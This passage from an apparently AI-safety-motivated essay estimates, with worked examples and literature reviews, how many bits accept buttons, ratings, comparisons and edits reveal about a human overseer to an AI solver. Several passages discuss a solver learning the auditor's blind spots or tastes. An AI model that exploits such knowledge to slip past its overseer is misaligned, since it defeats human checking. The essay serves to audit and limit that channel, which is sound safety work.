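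### A bar that the solver cannot see

In practice the solver is usually unsure of both the engineer's goals and her strictness, and not knowing her strictness makes her answers less informative about her goals. In the example with the cheap and light goals, suppose that half her days are lenient and half are strict. On lenient days her odds of accepting any bracket are four times what they were, and on strict days they are a quarter. If she wants cheap brackets, she accepts A 94% of the time on lenient days and 50% on strict days.

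Without information about what kind of day it is, the solver gets 0.09 bits about her goal from one acceptance answer, down from 0.19. With that information, it gets 0.13. A logistic duel still provides 0.54 bits, because the bar cancels when she compares two brackets on the same day. So if her mood follows the calendar, a seemingly harmless timestamp can increase what her verdicts reveal.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, measure how much unknown user thresholds hinder ranking when there is no other noise. Every item has a score between 0 and 1, and all users agree on the order of the items. Each user gives a thumbs-up to any item that scores above their own fixed threshold, which the platform doesn't know. The goal is to recover the full order.

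Each user gives a thumbs-up to every item on the list above her threshold and a thumbs-down to every item below it, so her ratings don't show the order within either group. To separate two neighbouring items, the platform needs a user whose threshold falls between them. Some neighbours are bound to lie very close together, and Villemaud and colleagues prove that the expected number of users needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, however short the list.

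They therefore ask how many users are needed for a nearly perfect ranking. Their error measure adds up how many places each item could be out of position, in the worst case consistent with the answers. With as many users as items, the total error grows in proportion to the length of the list, so each item is uncertain by a place or two on average. To keep the total error constant as the list grows, the number of users has to grow with the square of the number of items. For 50 items and 2,500 users, their formula gives an expected error of about 2, equivalent to not knowing the order of one pair of neighbouring items. In their simulations, the error reached the predicted value at around 50 items.

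One person could rank the same 50 items with about 280 well-chosen pairwise comparisons if the answers were noiseless. There are $50!$ possible orders, so identifying one takes about 214 bits, and each comparison provides about 0.76 bits on average, out of a maximum of one.

The users also need thresholds in the right places. The error contains a factor

$$\int_0^1\frac{f_X(y)^2}{f_Y(y)}\,dy,$$

where $f_X$ describes how the item scores are spread and $f_Y$ how the thresholds are. The factor is 1 if the two match, and larger otherwise. In the mildly mismatched case that Villemaud and colleagues simulated, it is 1.2. If thresholds were spread evenly but all the items fell in the top tenth of the scale, it would be about 10. This is roughly the position of a solver that has become good at its job. Most of its brackets clear the bar comfortably, and her acceptances stop telling it which of them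 she likes best.

Villemaud and colleagues assume a stream of different people, each with one fixed threshold, while the bracket designer has one engineer. If her threshold never moves, she behaves like a single user. Her answers split the list in one place, and no number of further answers reveals how she ranks the brackets she accepts. If her threshold drifts, she behaves more like a succession of users, and the solver can slowly work out her ranking from the different splits. Villemaud and colleagues cite evidence that people's rating habits do drift. But at one new threshold per working day, collecting 2,500 thresholds from one person would take about ten years. A solver that serves hundreds of engineers with similar tastes would collect them much sooner.

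These results cover only the order of the items, and a solver could learn other things about a person. Real answers are also noisier than those in the model. Villemaud and colleagues expect noise and disagreement between users to make ranking even harder, so accepting or discarding outputs probably reveals an order more slowly than in their model.

### Fitting the noise level

All of the figures for the two-goal example depend on $\beta$, which researchers often just set to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied what goes wrong with that default in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave simulated people four known goals, recorded five responses for each, and chose the $\beta$ that made those responses most probable. Then they tried to infer an unknown goal from five further responses, using either the fitted value or the default of 1.

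When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted value led to much better inferences than the default, and did nearly as well as the true value. Assuming too little noise did a lot of harm, while assuming too much did little. The two-goal example shows why. Suppose the engineer's true $\beta$ is 1 and the solver assumes 3. After she accepts A, the solver is 93% sure that she wants cheap brackets, when it should be only 73% sure. If she actually wants light ones, she still accepts A by chance 30% of the time, and each time the solver becomes confident of the wrong goal. A solver that assumed a $\beta$ of 0.25 would have moved only to 57%, leaving little to correct.

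Ghosal and colleagues also tested simulated people who made systematic mistakes. Fitting $\beta$ still helped for people who looked only at the near future or attended only to the most intense moments, but it made no difference for people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where fitting helped, inference was often much worse than with a correct model of the bias.

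The noise level also changes which kind of feedback is the most informative. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do, revealed the most when people were reliable, but comparisons revealed more when people were very noisy, even if both kinds of feedback had the same $\beta$. So the order that Jeon and colleagues had found, with demonstrations best at the start and comparisons better later for fine-tuning, doesn't hold in general. A demonstration is a choice from a huge set of options, most of which reveal little about the goal, and a noisy person often lands on one of those. In a comparison, the learner can choose two options that separate the goals it is unsure about.

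They did not study acceptances of finished outputs, but the two-goal example shows a similar pattern. With the same $\beta$ for accepting and comparing, and the logistic model for both:

| $\beta$ | One acceptance answer (bits) | Answers on both brackets (bits) | One duel (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A comparison gives almost four times as much information about the engineer's goals as an accept-or-discard answer when she is very noisy, but only about a third more when she is very reliable. Replacing comparisons with an accept button therefore loses the largest share of information for people whose answers already reveal little.

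Ghosal and colleagues ran a small study with seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals in a grid-world navigation task. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each goal, the researchers fitted $\beta$ to the feedback on the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but made no real difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people and one task are thin evidence, but the result suggests that an auditor shouldn't assume that the noise level for one kind of answer applies to another.

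Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration has a practical weakness because it relies on people adopting a goal someone else gives them. An engineer can probably judge brackets for an afternoon as though only price mattered, but her own habits will still affect her judgments. The calibration record also contains a lot of information about her, so the firm should keep it away from a restricted solver.

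Ghosal and colleagues advise a learner that is unsure of $\beta$ to guess low. An auditor has to calculate the information for every noise level that fits the calibration data and use the largest result. Guessing high isn't enough, because a higher $\beta$ doesn't always mean a bigger leak, although it does in the two-goal example. If both goals put a bracket above her bar, a perfectly reliable engineer accepts it every time and reveals nothing about her goal. A noisier engineer accepts it more often under one goal than under the other, which reveals a little.

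## Ratings and comparisons measured with people

An auditor who uses a response model has to estimate its noise level from calibration data. Asking people the same question twice is another way to estimate how much information an answer carries, and it needs no response model. If the engineer's verdicts on a batch of brackets in March are unrelated to her verdicts on the same batch in May, the March verdicts held no information about any lasting goal. The better one set predicts the other, the more both must reflect something lasting.

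Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, used this idea to measure the information in film ratings. They study recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products on the basis of past ratings. By a preference they mean a person's tendency to behave consistently as if she placed value on something. Nobody can observe that preference, $\pi$, but anyone who has two ratings of the same films, $R_1$ and $R_2$, can calculate the mutual information between them, which sets a lower bound on what one rating carries about the preference:

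$$I(R_1;R_2)\le I(R_1;\pi).$$

The preference is the only link between the two ratings, so by the data processing inequality the second rating can't carry more information about the first than the preference does.

Suppose the engineer accepts 45% of the brackets both times, discards 35% both times, and changes her mind about the other 20%, half in each direction. She accepts 55% in each session, so her verdicts would agree about half the time if they were unrelated, but they agree 80% of the time. Her two verdicts on a bracket share 0.27 bits, so each carries at least that much information about her preferences. At a 55% acceptance rate, a verdict can carry at most 0.99 bits.

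High agreement can be misleading when most outputs are accepted. If an engineer judges the same brackets in two sessions, accepts 90% each time, and gives the same verdict on 90% of them, her two sets of verdicts share only 0.09 bits of information per bracket. Unrelated verdicts would agree 82% of the time at that acceptance rate.

The true figure is higher than the calculated one because the second rating is also noisy. Similarly, two unreliable reports of the same coin flip share less information with each other than either gives about the flip.

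### Two assumptions and a missing condition

Kluver and colleagues list two big assumptions. The first is that the two ratings are independent once the preference is fixed. This fails if people remember their first rating and repeat it, which can make the calculated figure too high. The second is that the same preference produced both ratings. If tastes change between the sessions, the ratings agree less, and the figure is too low but still a valid lower bound. A long gap between sessions makes the first assumption more likely to hold and the second less likely.

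An auditor can use a lower bound to show that a channel reveals too much about a person, but needs the upper bound, or a response model fitted to that person, to show that it reveals little enough.

The figure also mixes information about the viewer with information about the film. If everyone loved half of the films and hated the other half, the two ratings would agree perfectly and share a full bit, but a program that already knew the films would learn nothing about any viewer. To measure a lower bound on what an answer adds once the solver knows the design, the firm would have several engineers judge each bracket twice, calculate the mutual information for each bracket, and average the results.

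Estimating how much information two ratings share takes a lot of answers, especially on a fine scale. A ten-point scale has 100 possible pairs of ratings, and 200 random pairs will appear to share about 0.3 bits by chance. On a two-point scale, 200 random pairs appear to share less than 0.01 bits.

### More points on the scale

Kluver and colleagues applied their method to data from an earlier study of recommender interfaces by Cosley and colleagues. A rating carried at least 0.423 bits on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale. The most a rating could carry on these scales is 1, 2.58 and 3.32 bits, so the measured share of the maximum falls from 42% to 32% to 24% as the scale gets finer.

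A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down may carry more information than the two-point figure of 0.423 bits suggests. If the two ratings were equally common, that figure would mean that people changed their ratings of about 14% of the films. If each rating had the same chance of misreporting a simple like or dislike, that chance would be about 7%, and a single rating would carry 0.62 bits about whether the person liked the film.

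Going from a six-point scale to a ten-point scale added no information. In simulations, Kluver and colleagues found the same pattern, with information rising as the scale gained options and then levelling off, at a lower limit for noisier raters. They also studied the predictions that a recommender makes from ratings. In Jester, a set of joke ratings, the scale used for the input ratings limited how informative the predictions could be, and a ten-point scale gave the most informative predictions.

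Finer rating scales give more information but take longer to use, so Kluver and colleagues proposed measuring bits per second. Using rating speeds from a study by Sparling and colleagues, they estimated 0.108 bits per second for a two-point scale and 0.188 for a ten-point scale. These figures imply that a two-point rating takes about 3.9 seconds and a ten-point rating about 4.3, so the ten-point scale gives nearly twice the information for about a tenth more time. A two-point rating would have to take 2.3 seconds to give as much information per second.

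All of these numbers combine data that other people had gathered for other purposes. Kluver and colleagues described an experiment that would measure them directly. It would split users between rating interfaces, have them rate a set of films and then rate the same films again later, and compare the bits from each interface. They said that neither they nor anyone else had run it yet.

Bits per second matter most when the person's time limits how much information they can give, as when someone clicks through hundreds of films. The engineer may study one drawing for an hour, and the number of brackets the firm needs limits how often she answers, so bits per answer and bits per delivered bracket are more useful for her.

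### Scoring against comparing

A ten-point score can reveal more than a comparison, but people may give scores less reliably. Nihar Shah and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned to one of two versions. In one, they gave a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number.

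To compare the two versions directly, Shah and colleagues converted each person's scores into comparisons by noting which of two consecutive items the person scored higher. They counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when people compared | Errors when people scored | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
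| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing gave fewer errors and took less time in every task. The gap in errors was widest for distances between American cities. People who estimated the distances in numbers got the order wrong 46% of the time, barely better than guessing, while people who picked the longer distance were wrong 17% of the time. The times are for whole tasks, and people who see items in pairs may give fewer answers, so they can't be converted to seconds per answer.

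The search-result and tagline tasks have no right answers, so their "error" is how often people disagreed with each other. Someone who wants a single correct ranking can treat this disagreement as noise, but for an auditor some of it is information that the feedback reveals about people, such as their different tastes in taglines.

We can convert the other five rows to bits using the limit on a noisy comparison, $1-H(p)$ for error rate $p$. A direct comparison of two circles carried about 0.67 bits about which was larger, and one inferred from two scores carried 0.32. For city distances, the figures are 0.34 and 0.005. These are probably underestimates, because each error rate averages over easy and hard pairs, and a program that could tell which pairs were easy would learn more from the answers. They also leave out what a score conveys beyond the order, such as how far apart two cities are.

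### Why the inequality doesn't settle it

Shah and colleagues conclude from their results that the data processing inequality does not apply to human answers. The inequality would seem to imply that scores carry at least as much information as comparisons, since anyone with two scores can work out which is higher.

The inequality is a theorem, so results from Mechanical Turk can't contradict it. It applies to the comparisons that Shah and colleagues computed from scores, which carry no more information than the scores do. But a person who compares two circles directly looks at them again and judges them together, instead of estimating each area and subtracting. Her comparison isn't derived from her scores, so the theorem doesn't determine which is more accurate. Shah and colleagues give essentially this explanation.

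An engineer may decide whether to accept an AI's bracket design by scoring it in her head and checking the score against a cut-off. If so, her acceptance reveals less about her than the score itself would, because it shows only that the score met the cut-off. If she decides some other way, a firm has to measure which reveals more.

### How noisy a comparison can be

Comparisons have less noise but only one bit of room, and Shah and colleagues worked out how these balance. In their model, a score is the item's true value plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison gives the sign of the difference between two true values after adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. This is the Thurstone model, with its bell-curve noise. People give $n$ answers in total about $d$ items, and the best possible method then estimates the values. In the worst case, its average squared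 error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}\ \text{ for scores,}\qquad\text{and between}\quad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\ \text{ and }\ \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\ \text{ for comparisons.}$$

The number $\kappa$ depends on how large the values can be relative to the noise and is never more than ¼.

Both errors depend on $d$ and $n$ in the same way, so only the noise matters when comparing them. Comparisons are certain to have the smaller error if their noise, $\sigma_o$, is less than $\kappa\sigma_c/\sqrt5$, or about a ninth of the noise in scores. Scores are certain to have the smaller error only if their noise is less than about a seventieth of the noise in comparisons. Between those limits the theorem doesn't determine which is better, and most real tasks probably fall there. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a few answers of each kind on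 items whose true values the researcher already knows, and estimating the noise from those.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a follow-up by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), extended the result to a broad family of comparison models that includes Bradley–Terry. Again, the errors from scores and comparisons shrink at the same rate as the record grows, so using comparisons instead of scores raises or lowers the error by at most a constant factor. The result requires a limit on how far apart the items can be, because the worst-case error grows without bound if some items win almost every time.

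Shah and colleagues also tested the prediction on three of their Mechanical Turk tasks. They repeatedly drew five people from each version and estimated the items' values from their answers. For city distances, where comparisons were far less noisy, the squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. Comparisons were slightly more accurate for piano notes, and the two were about equal for spelling mistakes, at 0.358 and 0.350, but both differences were small compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, comparisons reached 0.55 for distances and scores reached 0.09.

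### Comparisons with a strength attached

An interface can also ask how much better the chosen option is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team behind Meta's Llama language models asks people to grade their choices on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Two options and four levels give eight possible answers, which raises the most information one answer can carry from 1 bit to 3. Llama's training merges the top two levels and ignores the others, but a solver with access to the log would receive all four.

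The extra levels in a graded answer add information only if people choose them according to the size of the gap between the items. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that win-or-lose answers can rank items more accurately than graded ones when the ranking method adds up the answers for each item. (Their "binary" feedback is a choice between two items, which differs from the binary choice to accept or discard a single output.) Suppose three people slightly prefer A and one strongly prefers B, and a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 4. B wins on points, 4 to 3, although A won three of the four comparisons. They prove that, with enough answers, the chance of a wrong ranking from counting wins becomes negligible compared with the chance from summing strengths.

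In their model, the gap between two items affects which one a person picks but not how strongly she says she prefers it. The stated strength therefore carries no information about the gap, and dropping it loses nothing. The result concerns a method that adds noise to its totals. A win-or-lose answer still can't carry more information than the graded answer that contains it.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on MovieLens, a large set of film ratings. They subtracted each user's ratings of two films to get graded comparisons, then used 70% of the comparisons to predict the rest. Counting wins gave better predictions than summing the rating differences. This evidence is weaker than it seems because nobody in the data compared two films directly, and because the test scored predictions by which film won, which favours counting wins.

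Liu and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the strength of an answer does reflect the gap between the options. In their model, a graded answer equals, on average, the share of the population that would prefer the chosen option, so "slightly better" might mean that 75% of people would agree. They used these answers to train reward models, programs that predict how much people will like an output, and tested them on data unlike the training data. One small model was right 76.7% of the time when trained on win-or-lose answers, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A second model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with graded answers, and five levels did no better than three.

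Liu and colleagues generated these answers to fit the assumption, using another reward model as a stand-in for people. So the two papers disagree about how people use the levels, and neither includes a test with people who graded comparisons. A firm could test this by asking engineers for graded comparisons and checking whether strong answers are more common when the brackets are further apart on some independent measure. Until it does, an auditor should count all 3 bits in the ceiling.

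### What a finer scale shows about the rater

In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers then tried to predict 19 people's answers from the answers of some of the other 20.

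Simple averaging blends the collected answers with a typical distribution, while a small neural network learned from past questions how each person's answers relate to everyone else's. With 11-point answers, the network needed 54% fewer people than averaging to predict equally well. With five-point answers, it needed 44% fewer, or about ten people instead of eighteen. With two-point answers, it needed about seventeen instead of eighteen.

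Kagrecha and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a harsh rater, who usually gives lower scores than everyone else. A program that has learned this can use how low her score is today to estimate how the others feel. An answer with only two options hides most of this information, because mild and severe disapproval look the same.

A program that corrects for each rater's harshness has learned something about how that person judges, which is a small human model of the kind that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about. The results suggest that much of the value of a finer scale comes from this correction. They also suggest that a learning system gains less from modeling each judge when answers have only two points. That is encouraging for an accept button, because these two-point answers, like acceptances, are about one item at a time.

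Kagrecha and colleagues never asked a two-point question. They replaced each negative score with −1 and each positive one with +1, and flipped a coin for neutral answers. The Mechanical Turk results show that people who compare directly don't answer as their scores would predict, and the same could be true of people who answer yes or no.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared how well a program learned from different types of feedback. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and cars on a highway. The feedback included ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for general kinds of situation, and comparisons between those kinds. For each type, they trained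 a reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback, then trained a program to earn the reward that the model predicted.

Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Scores given to kinds of situation generally did best and held up well when the feedback was noisy, while reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Metz and colleagues think this challenges the usual view that comparisons are the best feedback to collect.

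How closely a reward model matched the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. In a simulated humanoid environment, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward. In a four-legged robot environment, a reward model closely matched the true reward, but the agent still performed badly. An auditor therefore can't use the improvement in a solver's outputs to judge how much it has learned about someone's goals.

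All of this feedback came from programs with access to the true reward, and Metz and colleagues added random noise of a similar size to each type. Real people may give much noisier feedback of one type than another, as they did on Mechanical Turk. Metz and colleagues could have tested accept-or-discard answers, since their definition of a rating allows a two-valued score, but they used a ten-point scale.

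### Bits per answer and per second

None of these studies measured how much people reveal when they accept or discard a finished output. The two-point film rating comes closest. But a film fan rates something she has already seen, and her rating has few consequences, while an engineer who accepts a drawing sends it to the workshop. The engineer may therefore take more care, which would make her decisions more informative about her goals. Or her decisions may depend more on stock and deadlines, which would make them less informative.

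The film figures measure information about a viewer's preferences, including whatever a program could have predicted from the film alone. The comparison figures measure information about which of two items is larger, assuming each is equally likely to be the larger one.

| Kind of answer | Bits per answer | Bits per second | How the figure arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point film rating | at least 0.42 | at least 0.11 | Kluver and colleagues calculated it from repeated ratings by people, with speeds from a separate study |
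| Six-point film rating | at least 0.83 | no figure | Same method |
| Ten-point film rating | at least 0.81 | at least 0.19 | Same method, with speeds from a separate study |
| Comparison of circle areas | 0.67 | no figure | Derived from an error rate that Shah and colleagues measured |
| Comparison of ages | 0.44 | no figure | Derived in the same way |
| Comparison of city distances | 0.34 | no figure | Derived in the same way |
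| Comparison of piano notes | 0.28 | no figure | Derived in the same way |
| Comparison of spelling mistakes | 0.03 | no figure | Derived in the same way |
| Graded comparison | no figure | no figure | Ceiling of 3 bits with eight possible answers; tests used simulated answers or answers derived from ratings |
| Accepting or discarding a finished output | no figure | no figure | Apparently never measured |

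## What an edit reveals

An engineer who edits a drawing of a bracket can return any version she likes, and her edit shows the solver what she changed and what she left alone.

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) sorts the ways people teach machines, partly by how many responses each allows. For a correction, that number multiplies with every step the person changes. If she changes ten steps and each has four possible replacements, she has picked one of about a million combinations, as well as which steps to change.

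### Pricing an edit

An auditor can still put a price on each edit. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe an editor as a probability distribution over edited versions, given the draft. A solver that predicts edits has its own estimate of that distribution. If $q(e\mid d)$ is the probability it gave to the edited version $e$ after showing the draft $d$, the price of the edit is

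$$-\log_2 q(e\mid d).$$

If the solver gave the edited version $e$ probability $q(e\mid d)$ after seeing the draft $d$, then it takes $-\log_2 q(e\mid d)$ bits to encode $e$ for someone who has the draft and shares the solver's predictions. The edit can't reveal more than that many bits about the engineer. Seeing the edit multiplies the solver's probability for any theory about the engineer by $P(e\mid d,\text{theory})/q(e\mid d)$. The numerator is at most 1, so a 10-bit edit can make a theory at most 1,024 times as probable as before.

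Suppose each bracket comes with a written specification of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text). The engineer replaces 20 of them. If the solver gave each of her replacements a one-in-eight chance, they cost 3 bits each, or 60 bits together. The solver also learns where they stand, and the price of that depends on how well it could guess:

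- If she rewrites one unbroken passage, there are 80,200 passages she could have picked, which makes 16 bits.
- If the solver had narrowed the likely places down to 40 tokens and expected her to change half of them, each of the 40 costs 1 bit.
- If the solver gave every token a 5% chance of being replaced, the 20 replaced tokens cost 4.3 bits each and the 380 others 0.07 bits each, or 115 bits in all.

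| Where the 20 replaced tokens stand | Price of the edit (bits) | Acceptance signals with the same ceiling, at 50% accepted | The same, at 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken passage | 76 | 76 | 163 |
| Among 40 likely tokens | 100 | 100 | 213 |
| Anywhere | 175 | 175 | 372 |

One modest edit can provide as much information as a few hundred clicks on an accept button. The figure of 3 bits assumes that the solver can predict her words fairly well. If all 100,000 possible tokens were equally likely, each replacement would provide about 17 bits.

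The number of bits counted for an edit depends on the solver as well as on the engineer. The count falls as the solver gets better at predicting her edits, so an auditor who sees it drop from 175 bits to 76 shouldn't conclude that the channel has become safer. The solver may already have learned a lot about her.

The amount of information in an edit can also differ greatly from the edit's size. Most research measures size by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If the engineer deletes three sentences from a ten-sentence specification, the distance may be 100 tokens. But there are only 1,024 ways to keep or delete each of ten sentences, so if the solver expected her only to delete whole sentences and gave every pattern equal probability, the edit carries 10 bits of information.

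### A wrong load and a matter of taste

Much of what an edit reveals may have nothing to do with the person who made it. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) asked people to correct machine-written descriptions of short videos. In one example, the description says a person is carrying bags of books upstairs, and the correction changes the books to paper towels. The correction gives a model information about the video, but nearly anyone who watched it would have made the same change.

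The engineer makes edits of this kind too. Suppose the specification gives the pump's load as 4 kilonewtons when it is really 6. She corrects the load and the plate thickness and bolt size that depend on it. She also changes "must" to "should" in the notes to the welders and adds 2 mm to a flange that had already passed simulation. The corrected load is a fact about the pump, but the softer wording and extra steel reveal something about her, and the steel shows a priority she may never have put into words.

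If $E$ is the edit, $D$ the draft, $W$ the facts of the job and $G$ her goals, the entropy of the edit splits into three parts:

$$H(E\mid D)=I(W;E\mid D)+I(G;E\mid D,W)+H(E\mid D,W,G).$$

The information in a user's edit has three parts: what it reveals about the job, what it reveals about her goals to a solver that already has the facts, and whatever neither explains, such as her choosing "roughly" over "about". The average number of bits needed to encode the edit is at least the sum of the three, so it is an upper bound on what the edit reveals about her goals, and usually a loose one.

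An auditor can tighten this estimate by measuring the edit's information content twice, the second time with the correct load in the job description. If it falls from 100 bits to 35, roughly 65 bits concerned the pump. The remaining 35 still include arbitrary choices of wording. To estimate those, the firm could give the editor the same draft again after some weeks, as in Kluver and colleagues' test of film ratings, and see which changes she repeats.

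Some edits can't be clearly attributed to either personal preference or knowledge of the task. An engineer may thicken a flange because she likes a margin, or because she knows that the pump vibrates. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) write in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that edits show preferences only implicitly and can be interpreted in several ways. An auditor who wants to avoid underestimating how much edits reveal about a person should count the doubtful bits as personal.

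The parts she leaves unchanged also reveal something about her. If the specification contains a wrong weld symbol and she corrects the load but not the weld, the solver has evidence that she doesn't check welds. The number of bits already includes this, because the solver's predictions cover unchanged tokens too. But in the example where every token had a 5% chance of being replaced, an unchanged token adds only 0.07 bits, even though a blind spot is among the most dangerous things a solver could learn about the person who audits it.

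### Learning from slight improvements

The engineer rarely has time to turn a draft into the best bracket she can imagine. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) showed that a learner doesn't need her to. In coactive learning, the system shows an output $y_t$ in each round and the user returns an output $\bar y_t$ that she likes a little better. The system never sees a score. This resembles a comparison, but the user supplies one of the two options, whereas in a duel the learner picks both.

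To measure how good her edits are, Shivaswamy and Joachims compare the improvement she makes with the improvement that was possible. If $U$ is the value of an output to her and $y_t^*$ is the best output for that round, her feedback is $\alpha$-informative when

$$U(\bar y_t)-U(y_t)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\big[U(y_t^*)-U(y_t)\big]-\xi_t.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, each edit closes at least a tenth of the gap between the draft and the best output. The slack $\xi_t$ covers edits that close less of the gap or make the draft worse.

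Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each output by a list of features $\phi(y)$, such as weight, price and flange thickness. It assumes that she values an output by a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights $w_*$. It keeps an estimate of the weights, shows the output that scores best under that estimate, and after each edit adds $\phi(\bar y_t)-\phi(y_t)$ to the estimate. If she thickens the flange, the estimated weight on flange thickness goes up.

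Its average regret, which is the value lost per round by not showing the best output, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t+\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt T}$$

after $T$ rounds, where $R$ is the largest length a feature list can have. The proof compares two quantities. Because the algorithm always shows its current favourite, each edit pulls against its guess or leaves it neutral, and this keeps the guess from growing longer than $2R\sqrt T$. Meanwhile, the overlap between the guess and the true weights equals the total value of all her improvements. The overlap can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so her improvements add up to at most $2R\sqrt T\,\lVert w_*\rVert$. If each one closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, the gaps add up to at most $1/\alpha$ times that.

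No gap can be larger than $2R\lVert w_*\rVert$, so without slack the formula bounds average regret by the worst possible gap divided by $\alpha\sqrt T$. If she always returns the best bracket, average regret after 100 edits is at most a tenth of the worst gap. If she closes only a tenth of the gap each time, the formula guarantees nothing after 100 edits, and it takes 10,000 edits to get the same bound.

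In practice, the penalty for weak edits was much smaller. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users who reordered web-search results, regret at $\alpha=0.1$ was much less than ten times the regret at $\alpha=1$, because edits that only had to be slightly better were often much better. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt T$ rate in general. Their proof uses a series of jobs that each depend on a feature no earlier job had, so past edits don't help with the next one, which is far from the situation of a firm that orders brackets all year.

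How much a slight improvement reveals depends on what the solver knows about how she edits. Suppose her favourite flange thickness is equally likely to be any whole number of millimetres from 5 to 20, and she likes a flange less the further it is from that thickness. The solver shows her 8 mm and she returns 10. If the solver knows only that she likes 10 better than 8, it can rule out 9 mm and below, so the edit reveals 0.54 bits. If it knows that she always closes at least half the gap, only 10, 11 and 12 remain, and the edit reveals 2.4 bits. If it knows that she always goes straight to her favourite, the edit reveals 4 bits. The auditor's figure for an edit is an upper limit in all three cases, so the auditor can use it without knowing how thorough she is.

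Coactive learning also shows that people can edit without meaning to. Shivaswamy and Joachims used search records from 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result that a student clicked to the top of the original list and treated the new list as the student's edit. Human judges' relevance scores favored the new list for about 60% of queries and the original for about 10%. An AI that designs brackets could get edits of this kind by logging which parts of a drawing an engineer zooms in on, even if she thinks she is only clicking accept.

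The perceptron can learn only about features it already has. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) treats this as a defect and extends the method so that users can critique examples. For a restricted solver, though, a fixed list of features has some appeal. If the list covers only steel, bolts and welds, the algorithm stores the engineer's tastes as weights on those features, and her anxiety about being blamed for a failure shows up only as a preference for thicker plate. A solver that can invent its own features could represent the anxiety itself.

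### Corrections to a robot's path

Coactive learning has a physical counterpart in robotics, where a person takes hold of a moving arm and pushes it off its path. Jeon and colleagues model each push she could have made as having the value of the path that would result. That path is the robot's original one, bent smoothly to pass through the point she pushed the arm to, with its two ends fixed. A single push therefore gives information about the whole path except its two ends.

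They also describe a simpler method in which the person supplies an improved path and the robot treats the correction as a choice between that path and its own. Such a comparison gives at most 1 bit. The information that this method ignores is still in the record, and a better learner could use it. By Koppol and colleagues' count, in a path of 20 steps with four possible actions at each, a person who corrects ten steps gives at most 20 bits by choosing which steps to correct, and 20 more by choosing what to do in them.

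*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) shows that the preference perceptron is a special case of a general method for learning from corrections to robots. Both have the same worst-case rate, so that rate applies whether people reorder search results or push a robot.

### Learning a writer's preferences

Most later work on text edits builds on an experiment by Gao and colleagues. In each of 200 rounds, a program summarized a document or wrote an email from notes, a user edited the text, and the program tried to make the next edit smaller. The user was another language model, GPT-4, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. For example, its preferences were "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" for Wikipedia pages and included emojis for abstracts of scientific papers. The writing program was never told which type of document it had.

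Their method, CIPHER, asks a language model after each substantial edit to put into words the preference that would explain it. For a new document it looks up the preferences it inferred for similar documents and adds them to its instructions. They compared it with a program that learned nothing and one that knew the true preferences:

| Average edit per document (tokens) | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
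| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| CIPHER, best version | 165 | 42 |
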